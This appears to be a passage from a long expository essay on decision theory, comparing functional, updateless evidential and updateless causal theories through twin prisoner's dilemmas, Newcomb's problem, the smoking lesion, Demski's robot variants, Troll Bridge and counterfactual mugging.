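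How likely an exact match must be to favor cooperation depends on the payoffs. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the game, which Alignment Forum's *Psychological Twin Prisoner's Dilemma* reproduces, the players get $1,000,000 each if both cooperate and $1,000 each if both defect. A lone defector gets $1,001,000 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. The same subtraction now gives $1,000,000 × r − $1,000, so cooperating is better if r, the chance of an exact match, is above one in a thousand. Kollin would presumably say that r is below even this threshold, but he would need a much stronger claim about r here than in the game with payoffs from 0 to 3.

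Yudkowsky and Soares say that the players reason the same way and use the same considerations, but not whether they are exact copies. Kollin accepts that FDT cooperates if they are. The agent in Levinstein and Soares's paper expects her twin to match her because the twin runs "(a close approximation of) my algorithm". Kollin objects that Levinstein and Soares never explain why a close approximation is enough.

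*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) considers a single game between programs that can read each other's source code. It uses the logic of provability to build programs that can cooperate without having identical code and never cooperate with an opponent that defects. But this doesn't answer Kollin's argument against logical causation. When the opponent reads the agent's code before acting, its act is a physical effect of that code, and Kollin's players can't read each other's code.

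### Ways to restore the link

Two agents that only approximate the ideal theory on hard problems could still follow it exactly on easy ones, including the standard Prisoner's Dilemma. They would then share a node for the easy problems, and logical UCDT would recommend cooperating. Kollin answers that this requires the two agents' sets of easy problems to be identical. If one set contains even one situation that the other lacks, the tables for those sets are different mathematical statements.

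This answer seems weak for simple games. If both players correctly compute what the ideal theory recommends in this game, it is hard to see why a disagreement about an unrelated problem should matter. Each situation could have its own node. Kollin considers this, but he doubts that there is an obvious way to divide the world into separate situations, especially if they vary continuously. He also expects important real decisions to be too messy for anybody to follow the ideal exactly. His argument is much more convincing for those decisions than for textbook games.

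Agents might also settle on the same way of approximating, just as strangers who have to meet in a city but haven't agreed on a place might all go to the main station. Kollin replies that a shared convention raises the correlation between the agents, which helps UEDT at least as much as logical UCDT, and that logical UCDT still requires the approximations to be identical. An agent with more computing power would also have to give up some accuracy to match a weaker one.

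The top-down picture, in which agents approximate an ideal theory, may be wrong. Kollin describes two developers who each give an AI system simple starting principles. The systems then improve themselves and eventually meet. The systems' choices might be only weakly correlated, in which case UEDT might not produce cooperation either. He points out that this does not help logical UCDT, since the systems may not derive their principles from a common ideal.

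Another proposal is for the agent to reason from the ideal theory itself. She can't compute everything it recommends, but she knows that her twin's algorithm depends on it, so she decides as though she were setting the theory's output. If her twin follows the ideal theory 95% of the time, cooperating is worth 0.95 × 2 = 1.9 and defecting is worth 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.1, so she cooperates.

Kollin is unsure that her output affects the ideal theory's. If it doesn't, she is only pretending that it does, and has no reason not to defect. If it does, Kollin argues, she is imagining an ideal agent who faces a twin who merely imagines being ideal. That twin believes the game is between two ideal agents and will cooperate, so her best response is to defect. The twin reasons the same way about her, and both defect. This last step is less persuasive than the rest of his argument, because each player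 expects to outthink an opponent who thinks just as she does. Kollin himself says it is unclear how to formalise the approach.

Even perfect followers of logical UCDT need an extra step when their payoffs differ. They then face different situations, so the algorithm's output for one player is not its output for the other. Kollin solves this by having each player choose a policy before taking into account which player she is. The policy "Cooperate as player 1 and cooperate as player 2" covers both roles, so choosing it settles what both players do.

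A reader of Kollin's post objected to his starting point, arguing that people add logical nodes to a causal model to get a practical picture of what happens when they decide. On this view, agents can draw the nodes differently for different purposes, and the placement need not follow the history of their software. An agent could therefore put herself and a near-copy under one node, even if their tables differ in places.

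This reply removes the need for an exact match, but leaves logical UCDT without a rule for drawing the graph. The theory recommends cooperating if both players share a node and defecting if each has a separate one. One could require agents to share a node whenever their acts are strongly correlated, but logical UCDT would then be hard to distinguish from UEDT in games with a twin.

### Rough predictors

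Kollin's argument also affects Newcomb's problem. If the predictor runs an exact simulation of the agent, the case is like that of an exact copy, and logical UCDT one-boxes. If the predictor is only a very good psychologist, Kollin thinks logical UCDT might take both boxes. But he adds that if the psychologist is approximating the agent's own algorithm, rather than the ideal theory, the prediction is downstream of that algorithm and there is a good case for one-boxing.

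What matters, then, is where the predictor gets its information. Physical UCDT one-boxes against a predictor who examines the agent's brain or code, even if it is right only 51% of the time, and a logical version that also counts ordinary physical effects should do the same. Now suppose that the predictor has never examined her. It knows only that she tries to follow FDT, so it works out for itself, with occasional mistakes, what FDT recommends:

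prediction ← ideal theory → agent's algorithm

What she does now has no physical effect on the prediction and, on Kollin's account, no logical effect either. Under logical UCDT she takes both boxes, while under UEDT she takes only one if the correlation is strong enough.

### Learning logical effects

Even if logical effects exist, an agent using FDT has to find out what they are, and MacDermott and colleagues argue that this is difficult. A randomised trial of policies would not reveal logical effects, and they think finding a method that does would take something like a formal theory of logical causality.

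The near-copy shows why an ordinary experiment doesn't help. If an experimenter rewrites the agent's program but leaves her twin's alone, he measures only a physical effect. If he also rewrites the twin's program to match, he has assumed the logical effect he was trying to find. He could instead leave both programs as they are and record how often their choices match, but that would give him the probabilities that UEDT uses.

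Schwarz doubts that the question makes sense. A mathematical function's output is necessary, so an agent following FDT supposes something impossible when she considers a different output. In mathematics, anything follows from a false statement. If the same holds for her supposition, then supposing that FDT recommends two-boxing would imply both that the second box is empty and that it contains a million dollars. He suggests that she instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses this act", which is possible.

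Kocurek (2024), in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, makes a similar suggestion. "My decision algorithm" can mean the function the agent actually uses, or whichever function she would use in the situation she is imagining. On the second reading, "my decision algorithm recommends one-boxing" could easily have been true, because she could have used a different function. Kocurek thinks this reading suits most people, who do not know what algorithm they use, and is enough for FDT to one-box in Newcomb's problem. The impossible supposition matters mainly for agents who are certain which function they use, such as an artificial agent with access to its own source code.

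However, this does not seem to help with the twin. If the agent had used a different algorithm, her twin could still have used the old one. For the twin's act to change along with hers, she has to suppose that their shared function gives a different output, which is again impossible.

For those cases, Kocurek argues that people can reason about an impossible supposition by temporarily reinterpreting the words that express it, and that the resulting probabilities can still be coherent. He also suggests that artificial agents might learn by trial and error which graphs of logical dependence work best for them. But which reinterpretations are reasonable depends on context, and he grants that the problem remains.

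The blogger Bentham's Bulldog raises this difficulty in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026). His examples include the agent's brother, two successive versions of the AI model Claude, and an almost exact copy. In each case he asks whether changing one algorithm would change the other, and he doubts that there could be an answer. Kollin assumes that there is an answer and that it is "no". If Bentham's Bulldog is right, FDT gives no definite advice about a near-copy, which is at least as bad as a "no" for anyone who hoped FDT would recommend cooperating.

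This supports MacDermott and colleagues' conclusion that UEDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. Anyone with records of how often similar programs match can apply UEDT to a new pair without deciding whether the two programs are the same algorithm. Kollin's argument also supports their conclusion, since UEDT would preserve cooperation between agents who are merely similar. That argument won't persuade a causal theorist who thinks defecting against a twin is correct, because Kollin assumes that a reasonable theory recommends cooperating with a similar opponent.

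UEDT is not an exact substitute for FDT, however, because it also counts correlations that don't come from shared algorithms, such as the one between the agent's policy and the gene that the predictor read at her birth. In that case FDT recommends taking both boxes, as UCDT does, because the output of her algorithm doesn't determine which genes she has. UEDT recommends taking one box, so anyone who adopts it to cooperate with near-copies must also accept one-boxing here.

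## Cases brought against the evidential version

Somebody who likes one-boxing may not mind that UEDT one-boxes against a predictor who has read only the agent's genes. Causal theorists have an older example with the same structure, in which hardly anyone wants to follow the evidence. Suppose that smoking does not cause cancer. A lesion that some people have from birth causes cancer, and it also makes them more likely to smoke:

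smoking ← lesion → cancer

The agent values smoking at 10 and cancer at −100. The remaining numbers are invented. Suppose that half of all people have the lesion, that everyone with it gets cancer and nobody else does, and that 90% of smokers but only 10% of non-smokers have the lesion.

E[U | smoke] = 10 − 0.9 × 100 = −80.

E[U | abstain] = −0.1 × 100 = −10.

E[U | do(smoke)] = 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −40.

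E[U | do(abstain)] = −0.5 × 100 = −50.

In the smoking lesion problem, EDT recommends abstaining, although abstaining does not prevent cancer. According to Demski's *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, this problem has been a more popular argument for CDT around LessWrong than Newcomb's problem, in which CDT agents end up poor. If the lesion influences people's policies and not just their acts, the same reasoning applies to UEDT and UCDT, so UEDT abstains and UCDT smokes.

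### The tickle defence

The story leaves out how the lesion causes smoking. Suppose it produces an urge, which she can feel before she decides. Of 1,000 people, 500 feel the urge, and 450 of them have the lesion, as do 50 of the other 500. Until now everyone has smoked if and only if they felt the urge, which explains the 90% and 10% figures.

An agent who feels the urge has already had the bad news. She is 90% confident that she has the lesion, and she will remain so whether or not she lights a cigarette:

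E[U | smoke, urge] = 10 − 90 = −80.

E[U | abstain, urge] = −90.

So she should smoke, according to EDT. This argument is called the tickle defence, where the "tickle" is the urge to smoke. Her act is evidence about the lesion only because it is evidence about the urge, so once she knows whether she has the urge, the act gives her no further evidence about the lesion. Statisticians say that the urge *screens off* the lesion from the act.

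It may look as if UEDT can't use this defence, since it ignores observations when it ranks policies. But the urge is something she observes, and her policy settles how she responds to it:

lesion → urge → act ← policy

The lesion causes the urge to smoke but does not affect which policy the agent chooses, so the choice of policy is not evidence about whether the agent has the lesion. Smoking regardless of the urge is worth −40, never smoking is worth −50, and the two policies that depend on the urge are worth −45 each. These values are the same under UEDT and UCDT, so an agent following either theory smokes.

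Some hidden causes produce no feeling that an agent could notice, so Eells proposed a more general "metatickle", which Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, explains as a fact about the agent's own beliefs and desires. Eells assumed that a common cause can make a rational agent act only by giving her beliefs and desires that favour the act. If she knows those beliefs and desires, her act gives her no further evidence about the cause. The same reasoning applies to the state of mind that Newcomb's predictor studied, so an EDT agent with this much self-knowledge takes both boxes. Eells and Jeffrey welcomed that result because they wanted evidential theory to respect causal intuitions.

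Brian Skyrms found a gap in this reasoning in 1982. He treated deliberation as a process, in which an agent starts out unsure what she will do and leans towards whichever act currently looks better. Let d be the difference between the probability that the box is full given one-boxing and the probability that it is full given two-boxing. One-boxing then looks better by

$1,000,000 × d − $1,000,

which is positive as long as d is more than 0.001. Following Eells and Jeffrey, Skyrms let d shrink to zero as the agent becomes certain of her choice. While she is undecided, d is large, so she leans towards one-boxing and grows surer that she will do it. Growing surer makes d smaller. Once it falls below 0.001, two-boxing looks better and she leans back. She ends up almost sure that she will one-box, without ever getting there. An agent who begins nearly certain that she will two-box does go on to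 two-box, but for many starting points evidential deliberation never reaches the causal answer.

Huttegger thinks Skyrms tied d to the wrong thing. In his view, d should shrink because the agent is learning about her own motives, which she can do while still undecided. He therefore lets d fall towards zero as she deliberates, regardless of how sure she is of her choice. d then keeps falling past 0.001, and almost every starting point leads to two-boxing. Huttegger calls the proposal modest, because the two theories can still conflict when an agent expects "not to be fully effective".

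The limit of the tickle defence helps defenders of UEDT. Self-knowledge removes the evidence that an agent's policy would give about things upstream of it, such as a lesion, but not the evidence it gives about a prediction made by reading the policy, which is downstream. The agent can therefore smoke, as Eells argues, and still collect the million from a predictor who inspects her policy.

### The charge that the problem is ill-posed

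Demski objects more bluntly to the smoking lesion. The story requires the lesion to make people more likely to smoke, but an EDT agent who believes the story doesn't smoke, whether or not she has the lesion. The lesion therefore has no effect on smoking among such agents, so the 90% figure cannot be true of them.

If no EDT agent smokes except by a random slip, a slip is no evidence about whether the agent has the lesion. Smoking is then worth −40 and abstaining −50, so they should all start smoking. Once they all smoke, half the smokers have the lesion, and the values stay at −40 and −50. Smoking is therefore the stable choice for EDT agents who know they are EDT agents. In the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Demski accordingly says that EDT and CDT do the same thing in this problem. He also credits Levinstein and Soares with a similar complaint about a variant known as Murder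 Lesion.

A causal theorist can reply that the agent may not know which theory she follows, or may wrongly believe that the general statistics apply to her. That is possible, but the example then shows what EDT does when an agent has poor information about herself, and the causal theorist needs to specify what information is missing.

### Robots that do not know what they want

Demski's repair does specify it, by imagining robots with two parts. An epistemic module holds a robot's beliefs, and a decision module combines those beliefs with the robot's utility function to value each act. The epistemic module has no access to the utility function, the source code, or the operation of the decision module. A robot therefore acts on its desires without knowing what they are, and can learn about them only from what it does.

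A factory has made equal numbers of two types of robot. Smoke-lovers value smoking at +10. The others value it at −1, because getting something to smoke costs a little. Every robot values being destroyed at −100. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers' serial numbers and destroys them all, whether or not they smoke. The robots know all this, but they haven't seen the list.

| | Smokes | Abstains |
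|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lover, if destroyed | −90 | −100 |
| Smoke-lover, if spared | +10 | 0 |
| Other robot, if destroyed | −101 | −100 |
| Other robot, if spared | −1 | 0 |

Some of these outcomes never happen, since the hunter makes no mistakes. The robots still use them in their calculations, because a smoke-lover doesn't know that it is one.

Suppose the robots follow EDT, except that each has a small probability ε of smoking at random. The others have no reason to smoke, so they do so with probability ε. If smoke-lovers also smoked that rarely, smoking would be no evidence of a robot's type. A smoke-lover would value smoking at −40 and abstaining at −50, and it would smoke. If smoke-lovers always smoked, a smoker could be almost certain of destruction and an abstainer almost certain of survival. The values would be about −90 and 0, and it would abstain. The only stable rate lies between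 these, where smoke-lovers are indifferent. (Demski suggests that a little noise in their calculations could hold them there.)

Let s be the probability that a smoking robot is a smoke-lover, and a the probability that an abstaining robot is one. A smoke-lover then calculates:

E[U | smoke] = 10 − 100s.

E[U | abstain] = −100a.

These are equal when s − a = 0.1. Since hardly any robots smoke, abstaining is almost no evidence of type, so a is about 0.5 and s must be 0.6. If smoke-lovers smoke k times as often as the others, s is k/(k + 1), which makes k = 1.5. EDT smoke-lovers therefore smoke with probability 1.5ε. With 10,000 robots of each type and ε at 1%, about 150 smoke-lovers and 100 others smoke, and the hunter destroys 60% of the smokers. A smoke-lover values both acts at −50, and the other robots value smoking at −61 and abstaining at −50, so neither type has a reason to change.

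A CDT smoke-lover believes it has a 50% chance of being destroyed whether or not it smokes. It expects −40 from smoking and −50 from not smoking, so it always smokes. The hunter destroys every smoke-lover regardless, so the CDT robot ends with −90, while the EDT robot nearly always ends with −100.

A commenter on the post worked out the general case. If smoke-lovers make up a share n of all robots, s has to equal n + 0.1:

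kn / (kn + 1 − n) = n + 0.1,

which gives

k = 1 + 1/(9n − 10n²).

When 10% or 80% of the robots are smoke-lovers, k is 2.25. As n approaches 90%, k grows without limit, because smoking would have to make a robot certain that it is a smoke-lover. Above 90%, even that certainty is not bad enough news to outweigh the pleasure of smoking. Smoke-lovers then smoke with probability 10 − 9/n, which does not depend on ε and is about 53% when n is 95%. The commenter confirmed both formulas with a small simulation.

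### Why updatelessness does not help the robots

An updateless agent solves the termite problem by ignoring the letter, but the robots have received no letter or other observation to ignore. Being a smoke-lover affects both what a robot does and whether the hunter destroys it, so the two are correlated even in the robot's initial beliefs. Demski says that an updateless robot has no state of greater ignorance to reason from, or at least no helpful one.

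The formula for the gap between UEDT and UCDT gives the size of the error. For a smoke-lover with equal numbers of each type, the policy of smoking raises the probability of being a smoke-lover from 0.5 to 0.6:

(0.6 − 0.5) × (−90) + (0.4 − 0.5) × 10 = −10.

UEDT values smoking at −50 and UCDT values it at −40. The penalty equals what the smoke-lover would gain by smoking, so the smoke-lover becomes indifferent between smoking and not smoking.

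Another commenter suggested giving the robots richer policies, so that a robot could choose a program that consults its true utility function, such as "smoke if you are a smoke-lover". The commenter thought that both types might then choose to become CDT agents. Demski answered that robots that are not smoke-lovers would resist. Such a robot thinks there is a 50% chance that the program would smoke, which it counts as a loss of 0.5. It would rather write "never smoke" into the program, but writing that is evidence about its type, so the original difficulty returns. The commenter conceded the point and called the setting confusing.

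Demski admits that this is "simply a bad agent design", though he thinks it captures something about people's ignorance of their own values and could describe extrapolated versions of current AI systems. He would have preferred an example without the bad design. A third commenter offered one about a mission that is worth 100 if it succeeds and −1,000 if it fails. The agent thinks success is 50% likely, but it can give up 10 to run a calculation that will move this to either 1% or 99%. Under CDT, calculating first is worth 34.5 and trying without it is worth −450. The commenter argued that an EDT agent would skip the calculation and try, because it would see trying as evidence that the calculation had come out at 99%. Demski replied that EDT conditions on everything the agent knows, including the fact that it has not run the calculation. The commenter eventually withdrew the example. Ignorance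 about the outside world is evidently not enough to mislead EDT in this way, and the original example depends on the robots' ignorance of themselves.

### A case in which the causal robots do worse

The same ignorance can hurt CDT. In a reply under *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, a reader kept the robots and the hunter but changed what the robots want. None of them now minds being destroyed. For a smoke-lover, smoking is worth +10 if the hunter destroys the robot and −90 if he doesn't, because the robot then becomes ill from smoking and loses 100. For any other robot, smoking is worth −100. Abstaining is worth 0 to every robot.

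A CDT smoke-lover thinks it has a 50% chance of being a smoke-lover, and so of being destroyed:

E[U | do(smoke)] = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40.

It abstains. An EDT smoke-lover notices that no other robot would ever have a reason to smoke. If it smokes, it is almost certainly a smoke-lover, so the hunter will destroy it before it falls ill:

E[U | smoke] ≈ 1 × 10 + 0 × (−90) = 10.

The EDT robot smokes and gets 10, while the CDT robot gets 0. If the robots also smoke at random now and then, EDT does not guarantee this result. A smoke-lover favors smoking only if more than 90% of smokers are smoke-lovers, which requires smoke-lovers to smoke more than nine times as often as the others. If no smoke-lover smokes except at random, each calculates an expected utility of −40 for smoking and continues to abstain. In this example, EDT can therefore reach a good outcome that CDT can't, but it can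 also reach a bad one.

The reader who devised it traced both cases to a mistake in the robots' arithmetic. A smoke-lover allows that it might be some other kind of robot, then values what happens in that case by a smoke-lover's utilities. A consistent calculation would use each type's own utilities for the possibility of being that type. Every robot would then make the same calculation and come to the same answer, so no act would reveal anything about type, and EDT and CDT would agree. In Demski's case, smoking would be worth

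0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × (−1) = −45.5,

against −50 for abstaining, and all the robots would smoke. In the mirror case it would be worth

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−100) = −45,

against 0, and none of them would.

This diagnosis seems right, but consistency has a drawback. In Demski's case, the robots that dislike smoking now smoke too, because they don't know that they dislike it. The consistent calculation doesn't let a robot benefit from information that only its decision module has.

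Another reader denied that CDT goes wrong in the mirror case and retold it as a fairy tale. A magic sword leads good people to heroic deeds, worth 10 to them, and makes evil people itch for the rest of their lives. According to the reader, a good person who doesn't know she is good, and who lives among mostly evil people, should leave the sword alone. She might infer that she is good from a warm feeling at the thought of wielding it, but the reader argued that this would be extra information from introspection, which the problem rules out. The retelling makes CDT's caution look sensible, but it doesn't show that an EDT agent reasons badly, since she may infer something about herself from a choice that only good people would make.

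Demski called the mirror case excellent and looked for a rule that would handle both cases. He proposed ranking acts by their "gain", which is how much an act beats the alternative if the agent first updates on doing the act and then imagines an intervention that makes her do the alternative. In his own case this favours smoking. The reader showed that in the mirror case the gain from abstaining is 90 − 100a, where a is again the probability that an abstaining robot is a smoke-lover. With equal numbers of each type, a is at most 0.5, so abstaining gains at least 40 and smoking gains only 10. The rule therefore fails in the mirror case, and Demski agreed that it achieved less than he had thought.

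### Troll Bridge

Demski now considers a different problem, from his post *Troll Bridge* (2019), to be "the real smoking lesion". He credits the post's results to Sam Eisenstat. In the problem, an agent wants to cross a bridge guarded by a troll, who will blow it up if she crosses for a dumb reason, such as unsound logic. She gets +10 for crossing safely, −10 if the bridge blows up, and 0 for wading through the stream instead.

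The agent in the first version reasons in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. She searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I do this, my utility is that" and performs the act with the highest utility she can prove. The troll blows up the bridge if and only if she crosses and PA is inconsistent. Almost everyone believes that PA is consistent, but she can't prove it. As the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* explains, PA can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent, in which case it can prove everything.

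The argument also needs Löb's theorem, which says that if one can prove in PA that "if S has a proof in PA, then S is true", then S has a proof in PA. Let B be the statement "if the agent crosses, her utility is −10". The argument, slightly rearranged, goes as follows.

1. Suppose that B has a proof in PA.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. She can prove that the stream gives her 0, so she would cross only if she had also proved that crossing gives her 0 or +10.
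4. PA then proves that crossing gives −10 and that it gives some other number. It also proves that she crosses, since one can trace the steps of her program. So it proves that two different numbers are equal, and it is inconsistent.
5. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and her utility is −10.
6. So if B has a proof in PA, B is true. Steps 1 to 5 can themselves be written out as a proof in PA.
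7. By Löb's theorem, B has a proof in PA.

The agent finds this proof and wades through the stream. That is reasonable for someone who acts only on proofs, because she can't prove that the bridge is safe. Demski objects to her reasoning, because she is certain that the bridge would blow up if she crossed, when she should be unsure. She reasons as if her crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

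The likeness to the smoking lesion is close. The agent might have an internal defect, an inconsistent logic, which would lead her to cross and would also make the troll blow up the bridge:

crossing ← inconsistent logic → explosion

The agent then refuses to cross because crossing would be a sign of the defect. Proof-based reasoning resembles EDT here because it evaluates an act by adding that act to what the agent knows and working out what follows.

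The second version uses an actual EDT agent, who can weigh risks. She assigns probability one to whatever her logic proves and zero to whatever it refutes. If she ever gives an act probability zero, she performs it at once, a "chicken rule" that keeps conditional expectations defined. Otherwise she performs the act with the higher expected utility, and she wades if they tie. The troll now blows up the bridge if and only if she crosses because of the chicken rule.

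If she can prove that crossing gives −10, then crossing has a lower expected utility than wading, so only the chicken rule could make her cross. If it does, the troll blows up the bridge and crossing does give −10. By Löb's theorem, she can therefore prove that crossing gives −10, so she stays off the bridge.

This time the refusal looks like a plain mistake. If she thought there was a 1% chance that her logic was unsound, the expected value of crossing would ordinarily be 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8. The argument also doesn't depend on how bad the explosion is. Demski points out that she would give up the +10 even if the penalty for an explosion were only a millionth of a unit.

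Experience may not help her. If she sometimes crosses at random, the troll can count this as a dumb reason and blow up the bridge. Demski reports a stranger result for agents who use *logical induction*, a method of revising probabilities for mathematical statements as one thinks longer. Such an agent may cross safely for a long time, collecting +10 each time, until she finds the proof and never crosses again. An agent who learned only from rewards, without logical reasoning, could keep crossing if she started out optimistic enough.

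Choosing a policy in advance doesn't change the problem, since the agent observes nothing before she reaches the bridge. A UCDT agent could cross if her causal graph put the soundness of her logic upstream of her policy. If the logic had probability c of being unsound, crossing in the first version would be worth 10 − 20c, so she would cross whenever c was below one half. But an arrow from the consistency of PA to her policy would not represent ordinary physical causation, so she would need an account of logical causation to justify it.

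### What Troll Bridge counts against

In the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Demski says that it takes Troll Bridge to make evidential and causal theories really differ, and that EDT fails there while variants of FDT will often succeed. Kollin also understands Troll Bridge to be the case where logical UCDT and UEDT differ and people think logical UCDT is right. But he finds it unclear what the case shows, and he thinks his own case of two near-copies clearly favors UEDT.

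He doesn't explain his doubt, but the discussion of the problem includes some reasons for it. A commenter on *Troll Bridge* restated the first argument in a way that sounds sane. If I cross, I must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and so must have proved that I am consistent. Only an inconsistent reasoner can prove that, so the bridge will blow up. Demski granted that this reasoning is not obviously pathological, then compared it to choosing a move in chess. A player has to work out what a move would lead to before she can call it insane. If she assumes from the start that only an insane player would make it, she may reason in a circle, avoiding the move because it looks insane when her avoiding it is the only reason it looks that way.

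The chess comparison is persuasive about the circularity, but it doesn't show that conditioning in particular is at fault. Every version in which Demski finds that the troll succeeds relies on the chicken rule or something close to it, such as random exploration. Without such a rule, an agent who could prove that she will not take an act could also prove anything she liked about its consequences, because an "if" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. The chicken rule prevents such proofs by ensuring that she can't know in advance what she will do. Demski describes the result as a catch-22, since agents need the rule to avoid one kind of bad proof and it exposes them to another. He leaves open whether the answer is a full theory of logical counterfactuals or an admission that the problem is too hard. Troll Bridge is therefore good evidence that conditioning goes wrong for agents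 who reason about themselves by proof and guard against bad proofs in this way, but weaker evidence against UEDT as a standard for choosing policies.

### Agents who know their own minds

In his series *CDT=EDT?*, which he began in 2017, Demski argued that CDT and EDT are the same theory in the cases that should matter most. *Mixed-Strategy Ratifiability Implies CDT=EDT* (2017) contains a short proof. Suppose that an agent picks a mixed strategy, meaning a probability for each act, and then lets a random draw settle which act she performs:

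hidden causes → mixed strategy → act

The proof assumes that both theories use the same graph and probabilities, and that every act has at least a small probability. Its more demanding assumptions are that the agent knows which mixed strategy she is using when she compares acts, and that nothing except that strategy directly affects the act. Under these assumptions, the act drawn from the strategy gives her no further evidence about the hidden causes. Conditioning on an act therefore gives the same values as intervening on it, so EDT and CDT allow the same choices. Demski recognises this as a version of the tickle defence. He adds that approximate self-knowledge is nearly as good, because an act can provide less evidence as the error in her self-knowledge gets smaller.

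The assumption that nothing else affects the act is strong. Demski (2018), in *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)*, calls it the hardest to accept. In a note added to the 2017 post, he also concedes that XOR blackmail goes against the spirit of the result, since his framework cannot represent it.

*CDT=EDT=UDT* traces part of the problem to how these graphs treat observations. An agent has to accept whatever she observes as true, so she can't consider that she might be the predictor's simulation of herself. Demski turned to a framework of Jessica Taylor's, in which an agent may be unsure which of several identical-looking situations she is in. CDT and EDT can then each follow the policy an updateless agent would choose, if given a suitable rule for dividing the agent's confidence among those situations. Demski first wrote this as an equation but corrected it after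 Wei Dai objected that the theories differ in how well they coordinate.

A comment on the post illustrates the difference with a driver who passes two exits that look the same to her. Leaving at the first is worth 1, leaving at the second is worth 0, and driving past both is worth 2. A CDT agent who is sure that she always leaves concludes that she is at the first exit. Driving on this once would take her to the second, where she would leave and get 0, so she leaves now. UCDT and UEDT compare whole policies, and both drive past the two exits because always driving on is worth 2 and always leaving is worth 1. Showing that CDT and EDT can each arrive at the updateless policy is therefore weaker than showing that they will.

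The 2017 proof doesn't directly apply to UCDT and UEDT. It assumes the agent's strategy is known and compares acts, whereas the updateless theories compare strategies. Demski notes that the causal and evidential values of mixed strategies can differ, so his conclusion would not apply to an agent who ranked mixed strategies. The proof would extend to policies only if the agent knew how likely she was to end up with each policy and nothing else could affect which one she got.

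In the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Garrabrant claims that the updateless theories differ only for agents with strange beliefs, and supports this by saying that Bayesians "get the tickle defense". By the condition for agreement, this is right about an ideal reasoner who knows every influence on her policy, since she learns nothing new about its causes from having it. For example, if the gene could influence her only through a tendency she had already inspected, both theories would recommend two-boxing against the predictor who reads genes.

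The smoking robots lack this self-knowledge because their decisions depend on a utility function that their beliefs leave out. They still break no rule of probability, since each robot updates correctly on everything in its epistemic module. Garrabrant's claim is true only if "non-Bayesian" covers agents like this, which makes it close to a definition, since any agent whose policy is evidence about something it hasn't taken into account is not ideal. The claim still matters in practice, because no real agent is ideal, and Garrabrant thinks that CDT's structure comes closer to giving real agents the right answers anyway. Demski suggests this is because an intervention cuts exactly the connections that full self-knowledge would have screened off. In the mirror case, cutting them without that self-knowledge does harm, because the CDT smoke-lover also throws away the one useful clue about its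 own type.

A defender of UEDT who relies on the tickle defence must also accept it in the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma. The shared code causes both players' policies, just as the lesion causes both smoking and cancer. An agent who knows how likely that code is to make her cooperate learns nothing more about her twin from the policy she ends up with, so UEDT now tells her to defect, as UCDT does. Demski accepts the corresponding result for EDT and looks for other ways to get cooperation, such as bargaining and updateless reasoning. The agent could instead refuse to use what she knows about herself, as she refuses to use the termite letter, and cooperate. But if she ranks her policies from that more ignorant position, her choice of policy again becomes evidence about her genes and whether she has the lesion.

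## From what time and with which beliefs the policy is chosen

An agent who sets aside what she knows must decide how much to set aside. Both updateless theories rank policies by what she would expect before observing anything, but real agents have been observing things for as long as they have had beliefs. UCDT's ranking also depends on when a policy is installed, because it values each policy by what would follow from installing it.

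### The date of the replacement

Consider an AI system that follows CDT and can rewrite its own code. On Tuesday it learns that predictors may confront it with Newcomb's problem, and it rewrites itself into whatever program will earn the most. On Friday it faces two predictors, each 99% accurate. One scanned its code on Thursday and the other on Monday. Seen from Tuesday, the values are:

| | One-boxing program | Two-boxing program |
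|---|---|---|
| Against the Thursday scan | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Against the Monday scan | p × $1,000,000 | p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |

On Tuesday the system can still affect the Thursday scan, but not the Monday one. It therefore writes a program that takes one box if the predictor's information dates from after the rewriting, and both boxes otherwise. LessWrong writers call such a program "Son of CDT". The Monday predictor can work out from the old code what the new code will do, so it almost certainly leaves its box empty.

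This is what UCDT recommends if the imagined replacement happens on Tuesday. If it happened on Sunday, both scans would be downstream of it and the system would one-box twice. Whoever draws the causal graph chooses the day by deciding which predictions are downstream of the policy, since the formula E[U | do(π)] doesn't specify it.

UEDT has no such cut-off. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (Stastny, 2023) compares Son of CDT with "Son of EDT", the agent that results when an EDT agent decides to become updateless. That decision cannot cause an earlier prediction, but it can be evidence of what was predicted. Son of EDT can therefore still act for the sake of a prediction made before it existed.

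A defender of UCDT might say that the policy should be chosen from the time when the agent can first modify herself, since doing so is already rational under ordinary CDT. But some agents never get that opportunity. Stastny describes them as "born into" the problem, and points out that they have no reason to act as if they had modified themselves just because self-modification would have been advantageous. Choosing the policy from the moment of birth would include these agents, but it wouldn't help them against a predictor who reads only their genes. Before birth, the agent has no policy to replace, and there are only the circumstances that will eventually produce one.

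The moment from which the policy is chosen could also vary by problem, always coming just before the predictor gathers its information. UCDT would then one-box whenever there is a policy that this information could describe. But this chooses the moment in order to get one-boxing, and a two-boxer could just as well choose the moment after the predictor gathers its information.

For people, the difficulty may be mostly theoretical. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, by Elias Schmied, urges readers to make a "great commitment", a single resolution to do from now on whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Schmied argues that the date hardly matters, because nobody has predicted people's earlier selves in enough detail to distinguish those who were going to make the great commitment from those who were going to adopt FDT. This argument is weaker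 for a computer program, because someone may have kept a copy of its old code.

### Counterfactual mugging

Even with the date settled, an updateless agent must ignore some of what she knows. Vladimir Nesov's *counterfactual mugging* tests how much she will ignore. Omega, an honest and accurate predictor, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives her $10,000 only if it predicts she would have paid on tails. Omega now tells her that the coin landed tails and asks for the money.

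Suppose that Omega's prediction is always right and that it is downstream of her policy. Both theories then give the same values:

E[U | do(π = pay)] = E[U | π = pay] = 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950.

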